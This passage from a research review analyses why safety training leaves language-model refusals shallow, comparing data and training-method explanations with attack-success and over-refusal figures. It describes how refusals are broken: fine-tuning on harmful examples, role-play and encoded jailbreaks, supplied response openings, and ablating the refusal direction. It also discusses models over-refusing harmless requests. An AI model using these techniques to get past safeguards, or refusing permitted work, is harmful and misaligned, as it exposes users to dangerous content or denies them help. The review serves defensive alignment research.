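The team designed its second remedy for models that lose their refusals in later training. When it trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, attack success rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and the model's probabilities changed most for the first few tokens. Harmless data had a similar but smaller effect. After ten updates on SAMSum, a dataset of dialogue summaries, attack success was 22.1%, and more than 600 updates raised it only to 25.5%. Qi and colleagues suspect that the cause is the cheerful phrase with which Llama had learned to begin its helpful answers. The summaries lack this phrase, so training on them requires large changes to the first few tokens, which may also damage the refusals that begin there.

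Their loss limits how far each token's probability can move from its value in the original chat model, $\pi_{\text{chat}}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log \sigma\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{chat}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

Its gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by a weight for each token. The weight starts at 1 and falls as the token becomes more probable than it was in the original model. A larger $\beta_t$ makes it fall faster. When a token's probability has doubled, the weight is 0.4 with $\beta_t = 2$ and about 0.97 with $\beta_t = 0.1$. The team set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, to keep the opening close to the original and leave the rest of the response free to change.

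Concentrating the restriction on the opening was important. With $\beta_t = 0.1$ at every token, training on the harmful examples still raised attack success to 86.2%. With $\beta_t = 2$ at every token, attack success was 0.5%, but the model could hardly learn anything new. After training on school mathematics, it solved 2.1% of the problems, compared with 41.7% after ordinary SFT.

This loss can preserve refusals that a model already has, but it doesn't teach the model to recover from a bad opening, and the team didn't test it for that. The team did test the recovery examples against further training, so the two remedies can be compared only on how well refusals survive it. The runs with the new loss also used a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten updates. The warm-up turned out to matter too when the team later tested it separately. The table gives attack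 success after further training.

| Further training on | No remedy | Recovery examples only | New loss only | Warm-up only | New loss and warm-up | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 29.1% | 89.4% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| An "obedient agent" identity | 79.5% | 53.9% | 69.6% | 44.8% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% | 23.1% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
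| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 0.9% |

After training on database queries, a change to the original safety data, the loss used in later training or the learning rate at the start was enough on its own to bring attack success below 4%. The damage probably depends on several conditions at once, so that removing any one of them prevents most of it. Similarly, recovery examples fixed the weakness to attacks that supply the opening of the response, but a different loss might have fixed it with the original data, so their success doesn't prove that the data was at fault.

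On the harmful examples, the remedies clearly differ in effectiveness. Recovery examples alone lowered attack success by about 34 points but gave no further benefit once the new loss and warm-up were in place. A model's developer controls the safety data but often not the later training, so recovery examples may still be the more practical remedy.

### Coverage and volume

If a model misses harmful requests in a certain phrasing, adding examples of that phrasing to its safety data can fix the problem. WildJailbreak (2024) is a dataset built largely on this premise. Some teams choose the examples by looking for failures. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes disguising harmful requests in several ways and keeping only those that the model refused in plain wording but answered in disguise. This left between 830 and 1,330 training examples, depending on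 the model. It is harder to tell whether such training also helps with phrasings that nobody added.

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, tested safety-trained models on topics and jailbreak styles that they had kept out of the training data. Their dataset, Egida, contains 2,949 harmful requests, which they rewrote in 20 styles. They trained on topics such as violent crime and cybercrime in 11 of the styles, and tested on illegal weapons, non-violent crime and health in the other nine. They used DPO to train two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 chat models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The rejected responses were each model's own unsafe answers, and the preferred ones were safe answers from two unrelated models.

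Training on the whole set lowered attack success by 10% to 30% on the unseen material. For three of the four models, most of the gain came from the first 2,000 examples. The smaller Qwen model improved steadily as the dataset grew.

So the gain extended to new phrasings, although one of the test styles was related to the training data. It came from ReNeLLM, the attack system that also produced two of the training styles. The training prompts from ReNeLLM hid requests in LaTeX or Python code, and the test prompts used a teaching scenario. The other test styles, including the role-play prompt DAN, are more independent of the training data.

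The team also trained models on one, two, four or six topics, and on one to twelve styles. Wider coverage sometimes lowered attack success, but not significantly, and the number of examples mattered more. This is limited evidence against the simplest data explanation, that refusal fails mainly because the training examples cover too few kinds of attack. All four models had already been through extensive post-training at Meta or Alibaba, so even the narrowest Egida training added to data of unknown breadth. Coverage might matter much more for a base model learning to refuse for the first time.

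The effect of data volume may also come partly from longer training, since the smaller models trained for 7.6 minutes on the smallest dataset and 1.6 hours on the largest. Repeating the small dataset until training takes as long as it does on the large one would separate the two effects. The results also varied by model. After 1,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, and the team found no explanation in the developers' technical reports.

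Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, scored all of these tests. On 1,000 requests that people also labelled, it agreed with the human raters 77.7% of the time, excluding cases the raters were unsure about. The raters agreed with each other 75.5% of the time. This agreement is high enough to detect a large fall in attack success, but Llama Guard's errors could easily explain small differences between datasets.

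### Where the preference signal sits

Preference data could make refusal shallow if the opening of a response were enough to tell good responses from bad ones. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the information that separates them comes early in the response. (The lead author, Xuan Qi, is not the Xiangyu Qi who led the work on recovery examples.) The researchers cut both responses in each pair to the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of their tokens, then trained reward models based on Google's small Gemma-2B-it. The table shows how often each reward model ranked the better response higher on the safety questions in RewardBench, a standard test.

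| Training pairs | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 82.2% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 81.6% | 80.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 74.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 73.8% | 67.6% |
| RLHFlow | 67.3% | 66.2% | 64.4% | 59.9% | 60.8% |
| SHP (written by people) | 79.1% | 80.5% | 78.3% | 77.0% | 75.9% |

Removing half of every response hardly affected safety accuracy. The pattern also appeared in SHP, a dataset of human-written text that the team included in case the pattern came from the way language models write. A reward model trained on preference pairs like these can do well without learning much from the later parts of a response, so a chat model trained against it may get little reward for recovering from a bad start.

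The team also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on the Skywork pairs. Its length-adjusted win rate on a test of general helpfulness was 24.9% when trained on full responses, 25.2% on the first half of each response, and 21.1% on the first quarter, which was about the same as before training. The paper doesn't report refusal tests for these models, so it remains a hypothesis that early signals lead to brittle refusal. "Early" also covers more text here than in the work on recovery examples. A quarter of a 300-token response is 75 tokens, whereas the KL divergence between Llama-2-7B-Chat and its base model was concentrated in the first few tokens.

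Preference training can suppress unsafe text further into a response than it usually does. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a staged curriculum and measures how strongly each suppresses the tokens of 200 unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models rose from 3.3 with standard DPO to 9.0 with the curriculum. The curriculum-trained models also resisted supplied response openings better. A curriculum controls when a model sees its examples, which is different from both their content and the loss, so this result doesn't clearly support either data or method as the explanation.

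### Who wrote the responses

Developers often use a strong model's answers as the preferred responses, on the assumption that better examples produce a better model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that this worked badly for safety. They gave the same SFT to six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They then ran DPO on the same 10,000 prompts from a public safety dataset, changing only the responses. In some versions, the preferred response always came from an outside source and the rejected one from the model itself. In others, a reward model picked the best and worst responses from a pool.

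GPT-4o scored each model's responses to 100 harmful requests on a five-point scale, and only responses with the worst score counted as successful attacks. The team also counted responses without a recognizable refusal phrase. The table gives averages across the six models.

| Preferred and rejected responses | Harmful, judged by GPT-4o | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Response chosen by people; model's own | 56.5% | 85.7% |
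| Larger open model's; model's own | 54.8% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o's; model's own | 53.8% | 77.3% |
| Best and worst from six small models | 28.3% | 63.2% |
| Original pairs labelled by people | 25.7% | 73.7% |
| Best and worst from all eleven models | 22.2% | 36.3% |
| Best and worst of the model's own | 14.3% | 54.2% |

All six models gave the fewest harmful answers when trained only on their own responses. The source of the responses made almost no difference to their scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

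Phrase matching and the GPT-4o judge rank the models differently. Models trained on the pool of all eleven used refusal phrases most often but gave more harmful answers than the self-trained models. The self-trained models must often have avoided the most harmful kind of answer without using a stock refusal. Souly and colleagues' results are a reason to trust the judge more than phrase matching on harm. However, *More is Less* is better evidence about which data prevents harmful answers than about which data teaches a model to refuse.

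The largest gap in the table also mixes two changes. In the three worst versions, the outside response was automatically labeled as preferred. In the pooled and self-generated versions, the reward model compared the responses first, so part of the improvement may come from better labels. The fairest test of authorship compares the model's own responses with the pools, because the reward model chose the preferred response in both. That difference is 8 to 14 points. With 100 requests per model, a rate near 30% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the gap is too small to be certain for some individual models (27% against 30% for Qwen2-7B, for example), but the same ordering appears in all six, which is more convincing.

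Wang and colleagues think the models learned to recognize a writing style. When the preferred response always came from GPT-4o, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few updates, and a linear classifier could separate preferred from rejected responses nearly perfectly. With self-generated pairs, the loss fell slowly and the classifier had more trouble separating the two groups. Training on pairs that were moderately hard to tell apart produced the safest models, since pairs that are too similar may not show clearly what makes a response safe. The team also tried to identify the stylistic cue in a version with a 51% attack success rate, but none of their changes solved the problem. The rate was 49% after they matched the lengths of the responses, 60% after they cleaned up the formatting, and 53% after they matched the responses' relevance to the request.

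If that explanation is right, the combination of data and method causes the problem. Any change that separates the preferred response from the rejected one lowers the DPO loss, so learning a consistent difference in style can be enough. SFT on GPT-4o's responses alone would not include this contrast, though it might fail in other ways. The experiment used DPO throughout, so it can't show whether training on the same responses with another loss would have been harmful.

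In Egida, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also trained models to prefer outside responses to their own, and the models became safer. This can be consistent with the results above, because they measured improvement over the original chat models, while Wang and colleagues compared sources of data with one another. Outside responses could improve a model, but by less than its own responses would. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also selected outside responses that were safe and trained the smaller models with a very low learning rate, which may have limited the damage from any stylistic shortcut.

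### Refusal examples that cause over-refusal

Safety data can also make a model refuse too much, though the effect varies widely between models. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested their models on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look toxic. Refusals stayed fairly stable for three of the four models with up to about 6,500 training examples. The 70-billion-parameter Llama, also the safest of the four, refused more than 20% of the prompts after about 4,000 examples. With 50,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama refused up to 35% of the main set and 70% of a harder subset. The largest Qwen model remained stable even with 100,000 examples. The team identified refusals by keywords, so the exact rates are less reliable than the trend.

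These results make the improvements on unseen attacks harder to interpret, because part of the large Llama's safety may come from a general tendency to refuse. Such a tendency does not explain well why three models improved while their refusal of harmless prompts stayed stable.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to the harmless wording around alarming words, whereas Röttger and colleagues attributed it to the alarming words themselves. To find these harmless triggers, the researchers used GPT-4o to remove the explicitly harmful words from training requests and keep everything else. In a request for a step-by-step guide to robbing a bank, for instance, the trigger might be the phrase asking for a step-by-step guide. A model that has seen this phrase mostly before refusals could learn to refuse requests for other guides as well.

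The paper reports that, in the model's internal representations, harmless requests it refused were closer to these triggers than harmless requests it answered. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish that the triggers caused the refusals. A direct test would train one model on the original requests and another on versions with varied harmless wording, then compare their over-refusal. The result would matter for repairing a dataset, because adding harmless questions about killing weeds would weaken the link between "kill" and refusal, but not the link between refusal and an ordinary request for instructions.

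Studies disagree about adding harmless requests to safety data. Qi and colleagues, who trained with SFT, used four harmless requests for every safety example to keep Llama helpful. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, who trained with DPO, advise against mixing safe and unsafe requests. The right mixture may therefore depend on the training method.

Whether a refusal comes before or after its explanation may also matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the statement that declines a request from the reason given for it. In a sample of 256 examples from a public safety dataset, most responses that refused did so before explaining why. A model trained on them learns to refuse before it has written anything about whether the request is dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues used reasoning-augmented responses that put the reasons first, and over-refusal was far lower than with ordinary SFT. Putting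 the same reasoning after the refusal would test how much of that difference comes from the order.

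## Experiments that change the training method

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse using SFT, reasoning-augmented SFT and ORPO, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data for each method. They then examined how each trained model computed its refusals, and concluded that the method, "not just data", shapes refusal. The three methods produced very different refusals, but the training data also differed between methods.

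### Three methods on three models

The team did not combine reasoning with rejected responses, because that would require reasoning chains for unsafe responses, which safety-trained models often refuse to write. They left out RL because they could not have given it the same training data as the other methods.

| Test and model | Before training | SFT | Reasoning-augmented SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
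| Attack success, WildJailbreak: Llama | 55.5% | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak: Gemma | 59.1% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak: Qwen | 51.2% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |
| Attack success, StrongREJECT: Llama | 65.5% | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Attack success, StrongREJECT: Gemma | 72.1% | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, StrongREJECT: Qwen | 33.3% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
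| Over-refusal, XSTest: Llama | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest: Gemma | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest: Qwen | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

ORPO had the lowest attack success on both tests with every model, although its lead over reasoning-augmented SFT on Qwen's StrongREJECT test is within sampling error. A summary table in the paper's appendix contradicts these results by listing reasoning-augmented SFT as having the largest reduction.

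Reasoning helped much more on StrongREJECT than on WildJailbreak, whose disguises are more varied. With Llama, it cut attack success on StrongREJECT to a fifth of the SFT rate but made almost no difference on WildJailbreak. The model's reasoning can also be wrong. One WildJailbreak prompt was a request for social media posts hinting, in coded language, that a public figure had joined the January 6 crowd. The reasoning version of Llama wrote that the request was for creative and persuasive content and was safe, then produced the posts.

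Ordinary SFT caused the most over-refusal in all three models. Its training data contained four harmless requests for every safety example, the same ratio that Qi and colleagues used to keep Llama 2 helpful. Llama-3.1-8B still refused well over half of XSTest's safe questions. Ordinary requests rarely resemble dangerous ones, so a model may learn little from them about which requests to refuse.

The StrongREJECT test used 60 requests, each in its original form and six altered forms. After SFT, role play worked on Llama 65% of the time, and a prompt that pushes the model to open with agreement worked 56.7% of the time. Reasoning reduced these rates to between 10% and 17%, and ORPO blocked nearly every attack. Qwen resisted role play better but was weak against encoded requests. Removing the vowels from a request still worked on its ORPO version 18.3% of the time, accounting for about 11 of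 the 16 successful attacks on that version. In Wei and colleagues' terms, changing the method most reduced failures from competing objectives, while some mismatched generalization remained. Adding safety examples in the missing encodings might fix this, but the team did not test it.

The team did not test whether ORPO's refusals hold up better than those from SFT when the opening words of a harmful answer are supplied, or when the finished models are trained further on other tasks.

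### How the training data differed

For both forms of SFT, the team combined 16,000 ordinary requests from Alpaca with 4,000 safety requests from BeaverTails, both public datasets. To get pairs for ORPO, they looked up the 4,000 safety requests in the original BeaverTails data and built a training set of 11,179 examples, which implies that many requests had several pairs.

This set is too small to include all the ordinary requests, and it probably includes none. The paper describes it as coming from BeaverTails, and the training appendix lists ORPO's settings without mentioning harmless requests. If this reading is right, ORPO used nearly three times as many safety examples as SFT and no other data, and each of its examples included an unsafe answer. Either difference could lower attack success regardless of the loss function.

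General knowledge scores are consistent with this reading, since a model that had trained on no ordinary requests might well lose some general ability. On 200 four-option multiple-choice questions, Llama scored 35.5% after SFT and 28.5% after ORPO, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Gemma scored about 53% after SFT and 45% after ORPO. Each score has a margin of error of around 7 points.

A model trained only on safety examples should refuse more harmless requests, but the ORPO versions refused fewer than the SFT versions in all three families. The ORPO loss may have caused this. Or many of the preferred responses in BeaverTails may be careful answers instead of outright refusals, in which case the data taught the models to answer.

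Longer training does not explain ORPO's results, since ORPO ran for about 260 updates and SFT for about 470. Both used three passes through the data and 128 examples per update, though each ORPO example contains two responses.

Reasoning-augmented SFT added reasoning written by GPT-4o to the training text but did not change the loss, so its gains on StrongREJECT are not evidence for the method explanation. The team describes all three starting models as base models, but Qwen has a built-in thinking mode, which the team turned on for reasoning-augmented SFT and off for the other methods. Qwen had therefore probably already been through post-training, which would also explain why it refused more than the other two models at the start.

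Nguyen and colleagues tested each method on only one dataset, so they did not measure how much data matters when the method stays the same. "Not just data" is therefore a stronger conclusion than their design can support. If SFT on the preferred responses from the 11,179 pairs, without any Alpaca requests, lowered attack success about as much as ORPO did, most of ORPO's advantage would come from its larger number of safety examples.

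### Inside the trained models

The team also looked for differences in how the models compute refusal. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a component called an MLP transforms the information at each token. The model's state after a layer is a long list of numbers called its activation.

A refusal direction is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. At layer $l$, with activation $h^{(l)}$, it is

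$$r^{(l)} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmful}} h^{(l)} - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmless}} h^{(l)}$$

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) removed this direction from the activations of Meta's finished Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 98% to 1%. When they added it, the model refused every harmless request in their test. Removing the direction had less effect on a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with SFT on Tülu 3, an openly published collection of post-training data. That version's refusal rate fell only from 99% to 79%, so refusal does not always depend so heavily on one direction.

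Du and colleagues also found that the refusal direction in base Llama had little similarity to the refusal directions in the two trained versions, while the direction that separates true statements from false ones hardly changed. Post-training seems to build much of a model's refusal mechanism but keep the base model's representation of true and false statements.

Nguyen and colleagues compared refusal directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions match and 0 when they are unrelated. Each method changed the direction from that of the starting model. In all three model families, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than to the direction from reasoning-augmented SFT. In Gemma's later layers, for example, the similarity between SFT and ORPO fell only from 0.8 to 0.72. In Llama and Qwen, the strength of the direction peaked in the middle layers after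 SFT and ORPO, but rose gradually after reasoning-augmented SFT.

The team treats this as evidence that the training objective shapes refusal. However, the largest and most consistent internal difference came from changing the response text, since SFT and reasoning-augmented SFT use the same loss but different responses. SFT and ORPO use different losses, but some resemblance between them was likely because ORPO's loss includes the SFT loss. Even so, the pattern supports the data explanation at least as well as the method explanation.

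It is also unclear how much two SFT models would differ if only their random seeds were different. The team recalculated each direction with different samples of test requests and usually found a similarity above 0.9. This checks how consistent the measurement is, but not how much training runs vary.

To find out which parts of a model cause refusal, the team used activation patching. They ran the model on a harmful request, replaced the activation of one part with its activation on a harmless request, and measured how much the model's preference for refusing changed:

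$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

$L$ is how much higher the model scores the most likely refusing token than the most likely complying token. A value of 1 means that replacing this part alone makes the model treat the harmful request like the harmless one, and 0 means the replacement has no effect. The value is positive for parts that support refusal and negative for parts that work against it.

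In Llama, the most influential component after SFT was a single attention head that worked against refusal (−0.33). Its effect weakened to −0.20 after reasoning-augmented SFT and to −0.15 after ORPO. The dominant component after reasoning-augmented SFT was an MLP near the end of the network, which supported refusal (+0.90), while ORPO spread the effect over several MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs dominated under all three methods, so changing the method does not always shift influence from attention heads to MLPs.

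Nguyen and colleagues suggest that SFT models are vulnerable to role play and similar attacks because their refusals depend on attention heads, which are sensitive to wording. The Gemma results make this doubtful, because the SFT and ORPO versions apparently distributed refusal in much the same way but differed greatly in how easily it broke. Refusal was spread evenly across the components of both, with effects between +0.24 and +0.47, but attack success on StrongREJECT was 31.0% for the SFT version and zero for the ORPO version.

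The patching measure also depends on the choice between a refusing and a complying token, so it measures the decision to refuse better than the ability to keep refusing through a long answer. Small differences may also be unreliable. When the team ran the same ORPO version of Gemma twice with the same settings, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless requests changed from refusal to compliance.

Finally, the team added or subtracted the refusal direction while the models were running. Subtracting it from Gemma's ORPO version reduced over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, while attack success on 250 WildJailbreak requests rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. About a third of this model's over-refusal was therefore unnecessary for its safety on that test. Adding the direction to Gemma's reasoning version, in the layers where it was strongest, reduced attack success from 36.0% to 17.2%. General knowledge scores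 stayed about the same, but the paper does not report over-refusal for this setting, so the model may simply have become more likely to refuse any request.

Adding a moderate amount of the direction to Llama after SFT cut its general knowledge score from 35.5% to zero. The damage from the same correction can therefore range from slight to severe depending on the model family, even when the training method is the same.

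### Four preference methods on the same data

Comparing preference methods comes closer to holding the data fixed, because they can all learn from the same pairs. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, with SFT on general instructions. From that checkpoint, they ran DPO, ORPO, PPO and KTO on the same mixture of general and safety data. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) needs only single responses labeled good or bad. PPO, the only RL method of the four, used a reward model trained on the same preference data.

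The 10,796 safety examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset, and each had one safe and one unsafe response. The team tested the models on held-out requests from that dataset and on two other collections of harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests that each model answered harmfully when it chose words with little randomness.

| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF (source of training data) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
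|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without safety data | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| Best of 16 SFT responses | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |

On requests like those in the training data, all four methods produced fairly safe models. On DataAdvisor, the ORPO model answered half of the requests and the DPO model almost none. The language model that judged the responses agreed with human raters on 98.4% of the harmful-answer labels, so judging errors are unlikely to explain such a gap. Both models trained on the same examples, so poor data coverage can't by itself explain why the DPO model generalized and the ORPO model did not. Comparing DPO with ORPO therefore gives better evidence for an effect of the method than comparing SFT with ORPO.

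The methods still differed in some settings. ORPO used eight times the learning rate of DPO and started from an SFT checkpoint, although it is meant to replace the separate SFT stage. The team adjusted PPO's KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, because false refusals rose steeply when the model moved further away. PPO's results therefore benefited from tuning against over-refusal.

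Janiak and colleagues suspect that ORPO generalized poorly because its loss contains the SFT loss. Copying the preferred responses may tie a model's refusals to the kinds of request it has seen. They did not test this explanation, for example by varying the weights of the two parts of the loss.

Nguyen and colleagues cite this study as evidence that ORPO generalizes poorly on safety, although ORPO was the safest method in their own experiment. Both results can be true, because Nguyen and colleagues compared ORPO with two forms of SFT, while this study compared it with DPO, KTO and PPO. ORPO could be safer than SFT and still less safe than the other three methods. Vennemeyer and colleagues also found that jailbreaks succeeded least often against models trained with ORPO, but they trained those models on ordinary tasks.

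The size of the difference is harder to explain. ORPO models answered half of DataAdvisor's undisguised requests in one study and at most 3.8% of StrongREJECT's mostly disguised ones in the other. The two teams used different base models and weighted the comparison between responses differently in the loss (0.5 and 0.1). Janiak and colleagues' training mixture was nearly half general instructions, whereas Nguyen and colleagues probably trained ORPO on safety data alone. These differences seem to matter more than the fact that both teams used ORPO.

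The "best of 16" row shows how much a good reward signal helps without training on it. The team sampled 16 responses from the SFT model for each request and kept the one that PPO's reward model scored highest. This hardly improved safety on DataAdvisor, where PPO reduced harmful answers to 0.4%. If all 16 responses comply, the reward model has no refusal to choose, whereas training with PPO changes which responses the model writes. With more random sampling, the 16 responses varied more and the rate of harmful answers fell from 88.1% to 73.9%.

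RL had no clear advantage over DPO in these results. PPO was safer on DataAdvisor, while DPO was safer on the other two sets. The team did not test jailbreaks or later fine-tuning, where on-policy responses may still help.

The comparison also can't show how much preference optimization improves safety over SFT alone. The SFT model had no safety training, so every improvement over it reflects both a new method and new safety data. An SFT model trained on the safe responses would have helped separate the two effects. The team didn't vary the preference data either, whereas the earlier *Unpacking DPO and PPO* did when it compared two of these algorithms.

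The ranking of methods, including which was best, changed when the team repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2. With more random sampling on both models, DPO's rate of harmful answers on DataAdvisor was 2.4% for LLaMA and 42.1% for Qwen2, while KTO's fell from 34.3% for LLaMA to 15.8% for Qwen2. ORPO was the least safe preference method on both models, at 45.8% and 59.8%, so its weakness is the more stable finding.

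LLaMA falsely refused at most about 2% of the harmless test requests under every method in the low-randomness runs. However, these requests were ordinary instructions, whereas XSTest uses harmless requests that resemble dangerous questions. The low rates therefore don't rule out false refusals of harmless requests that contain alarming words.

### Adding DPO after SFT

In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) studied Hausa, a West African language, and varied both the data and the number of training stages. They machine-translated 10,000 safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. People corrected 3,000 of the translations, which the team calls gold data, and left the other 7,000, called silver data, uncorrected.

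The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the gold data or on both sets, using SFT alone or SFT followed by DPO. They then measured each version's refusal rate on 200 harmless Hausa requests. Before this training, the model refused 9.6% of them.

| False refusals | Gold data | Gold and silver data |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 40.5% | 24.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.0% | 11.0% |

The extra data reduced false refusals by 16 points under SFT but made no difference after DPO, an interaction of 16 points. The SFT difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On average, the extra data had an effect of 8 points and adding DPO had an effect of 21.5 points.

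This only partly separates the effect of data from the effect of method. The larger dataset was also noisier, so quantity and quality changed together. DPO was an additional training stage, and the team did not run a control with an equal amount of further SFT.

The other measurements suggest that DPO may have succeeded by largely undoing the SFT. Lemofouet and colleagues scored the language quality of each model's refusals of harmful requests from 0 to 1. For gold data, the score was 0.238 after SFT and 0.023 after DPO, almost the same as the untrained model's 0.021. The helpfulness score on harmless requests was 0.255 after DPO and 0.256 before any training. DPO may instead have taught the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, as the researchers conclude, but these figures don't show which explanation is right.

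The helpfulness figures are also difficult to reconcile with the false refusal rates. The judge had to label each response as helpful, partly helpful or refused, and a partly helpful response earned half a point. If the gold-data DPO model refused only 11% of requests, its score should have been at least 0.445. The published score of 0.255 suggests that many responses were useless without counting as refusals, and fewer false refusals are little improvement if incoherent answers replace them.

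The experiment also does not show which version is safest, because every version, including the untrained one, refused all 500 harmful requests. The untrained model wrote such poor Hausa that 96.2% of its responses to these requests were of low quality, so it may have seemed safe mainly because it could not answer.

Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the lack of a data effect after DPO to the silver pairs, many of which contained two safe responses of different quality and so gave DPO little information about safety. SFT could still learn from the preferred response in each pair.

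*Value Drifts* reports a similar weakness in two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, whose preferred and rejected responses differ mainly in length, tone and writing style. Refusal experiments with such pairs would probably understate how much preference optimization can affect refusal.

SFT can be enough to make a model refuse plainly harmful requests. In Du and colleagues' tests, base Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of 100 such requests, the Tülu 3 SFT version refused 99%, and Meta's finished model refused 98%. The last two models came from separate training pipelines, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the stages after SFT. The SFT score also leaves later stages almost no room to improve on this test. A better comparison would test successive checkpoints from the same pipeline on jailbreaks and on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

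### Methods that work differently on different models

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) found similarly large differences between model families, though it studied another kind of refusal. The researchers asked models that process images questions that a picture could not answer, so a good response was to decline for lack of evidence. They compared several training methods on two InternVL3 models and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

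| Refusal of unanswerable questions | Before training | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 40.4% | 83.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 31.1% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 88.7% | 94.2% |

DPO barely changed the larger InternVL3 model but made the Qwen model refuse nearly nine times in ten, so a team's conclusions about DPO could depend on which model it tested. ORPO behaved much like SFT on all three models. In Nguyen and colleagues' models, by contrast, ORPO was much safer than SFT on most tests, even though the two methods produced similar refusal directions.

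Some responses combined refusal language with an attempt to answer. They made up as much as 33.2% of InternVL3-2B's ORPO responses and 30.8% of its SFT responses. The judge gave each one a single main label, counting some as refusals and others as answers, so a higher refusal rate did not always mean that a model had withheld an answer. None of the trained versions refused requests to describe an image. Those requests were easy to tell apart from the unanswerable questions, so they test for indiscriminate refusal but not for mistakes on borderline questions.

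## Mathematical arguments that standard training makes refusal shallow

If the training method makes refusal shallow regardless of the examples used, developers can't solve the problem by collecting more examples. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) argues that RLHF has this effect. The paper contains no experiments. It derives how strongly training acts on each token from the RLHF objective, and concludes that the pressure to avoid harm vanishes once earlier tokens have determined whether the response is harmful. Other teams have made related arguments about SFT and DPO and have tested remedies.

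### Expected harm, token by token

Young gives each complete response $y$ a harm score $H(y)$ from 0 to 1 and assumes that training minimizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[H(y)] + \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\right]$$

This is the RLHF objective with low harm as the reward. A larger $\lambda$ makes avoiding harm more important relative to staying close to the base model.

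Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished response given its first $t$ tokens, with the model writing the rest. Each new token can change this expectation:

$$\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}, \qquad I_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta_t^2\right]$$

The changes average zero because $h_{t-1}$ already accounts for every possible next token, which makes the sequence a martingale. Young calls $I_t$ the harm information at token $t$. Summed over the whole response, $I_t$ equals the variance of harm, so it measures how much of the uncertainty about harm each token resolves.

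For example, a two-token response might start with "Sure" or "Sorry", each with probability 0.5, and be harmful exactly when it starts with "Sure". Expected harm starts at 0.5 and moves to 1 or 0 after the first token, a change of 0.5 either way, so the first token's harm information is 0.5² = 0.25. The second token can't change the outcome, so its harm information is 0.

Young then shows that the gradient of expected harm is a sum of one covariance per token:

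$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[H(y)] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}\left(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

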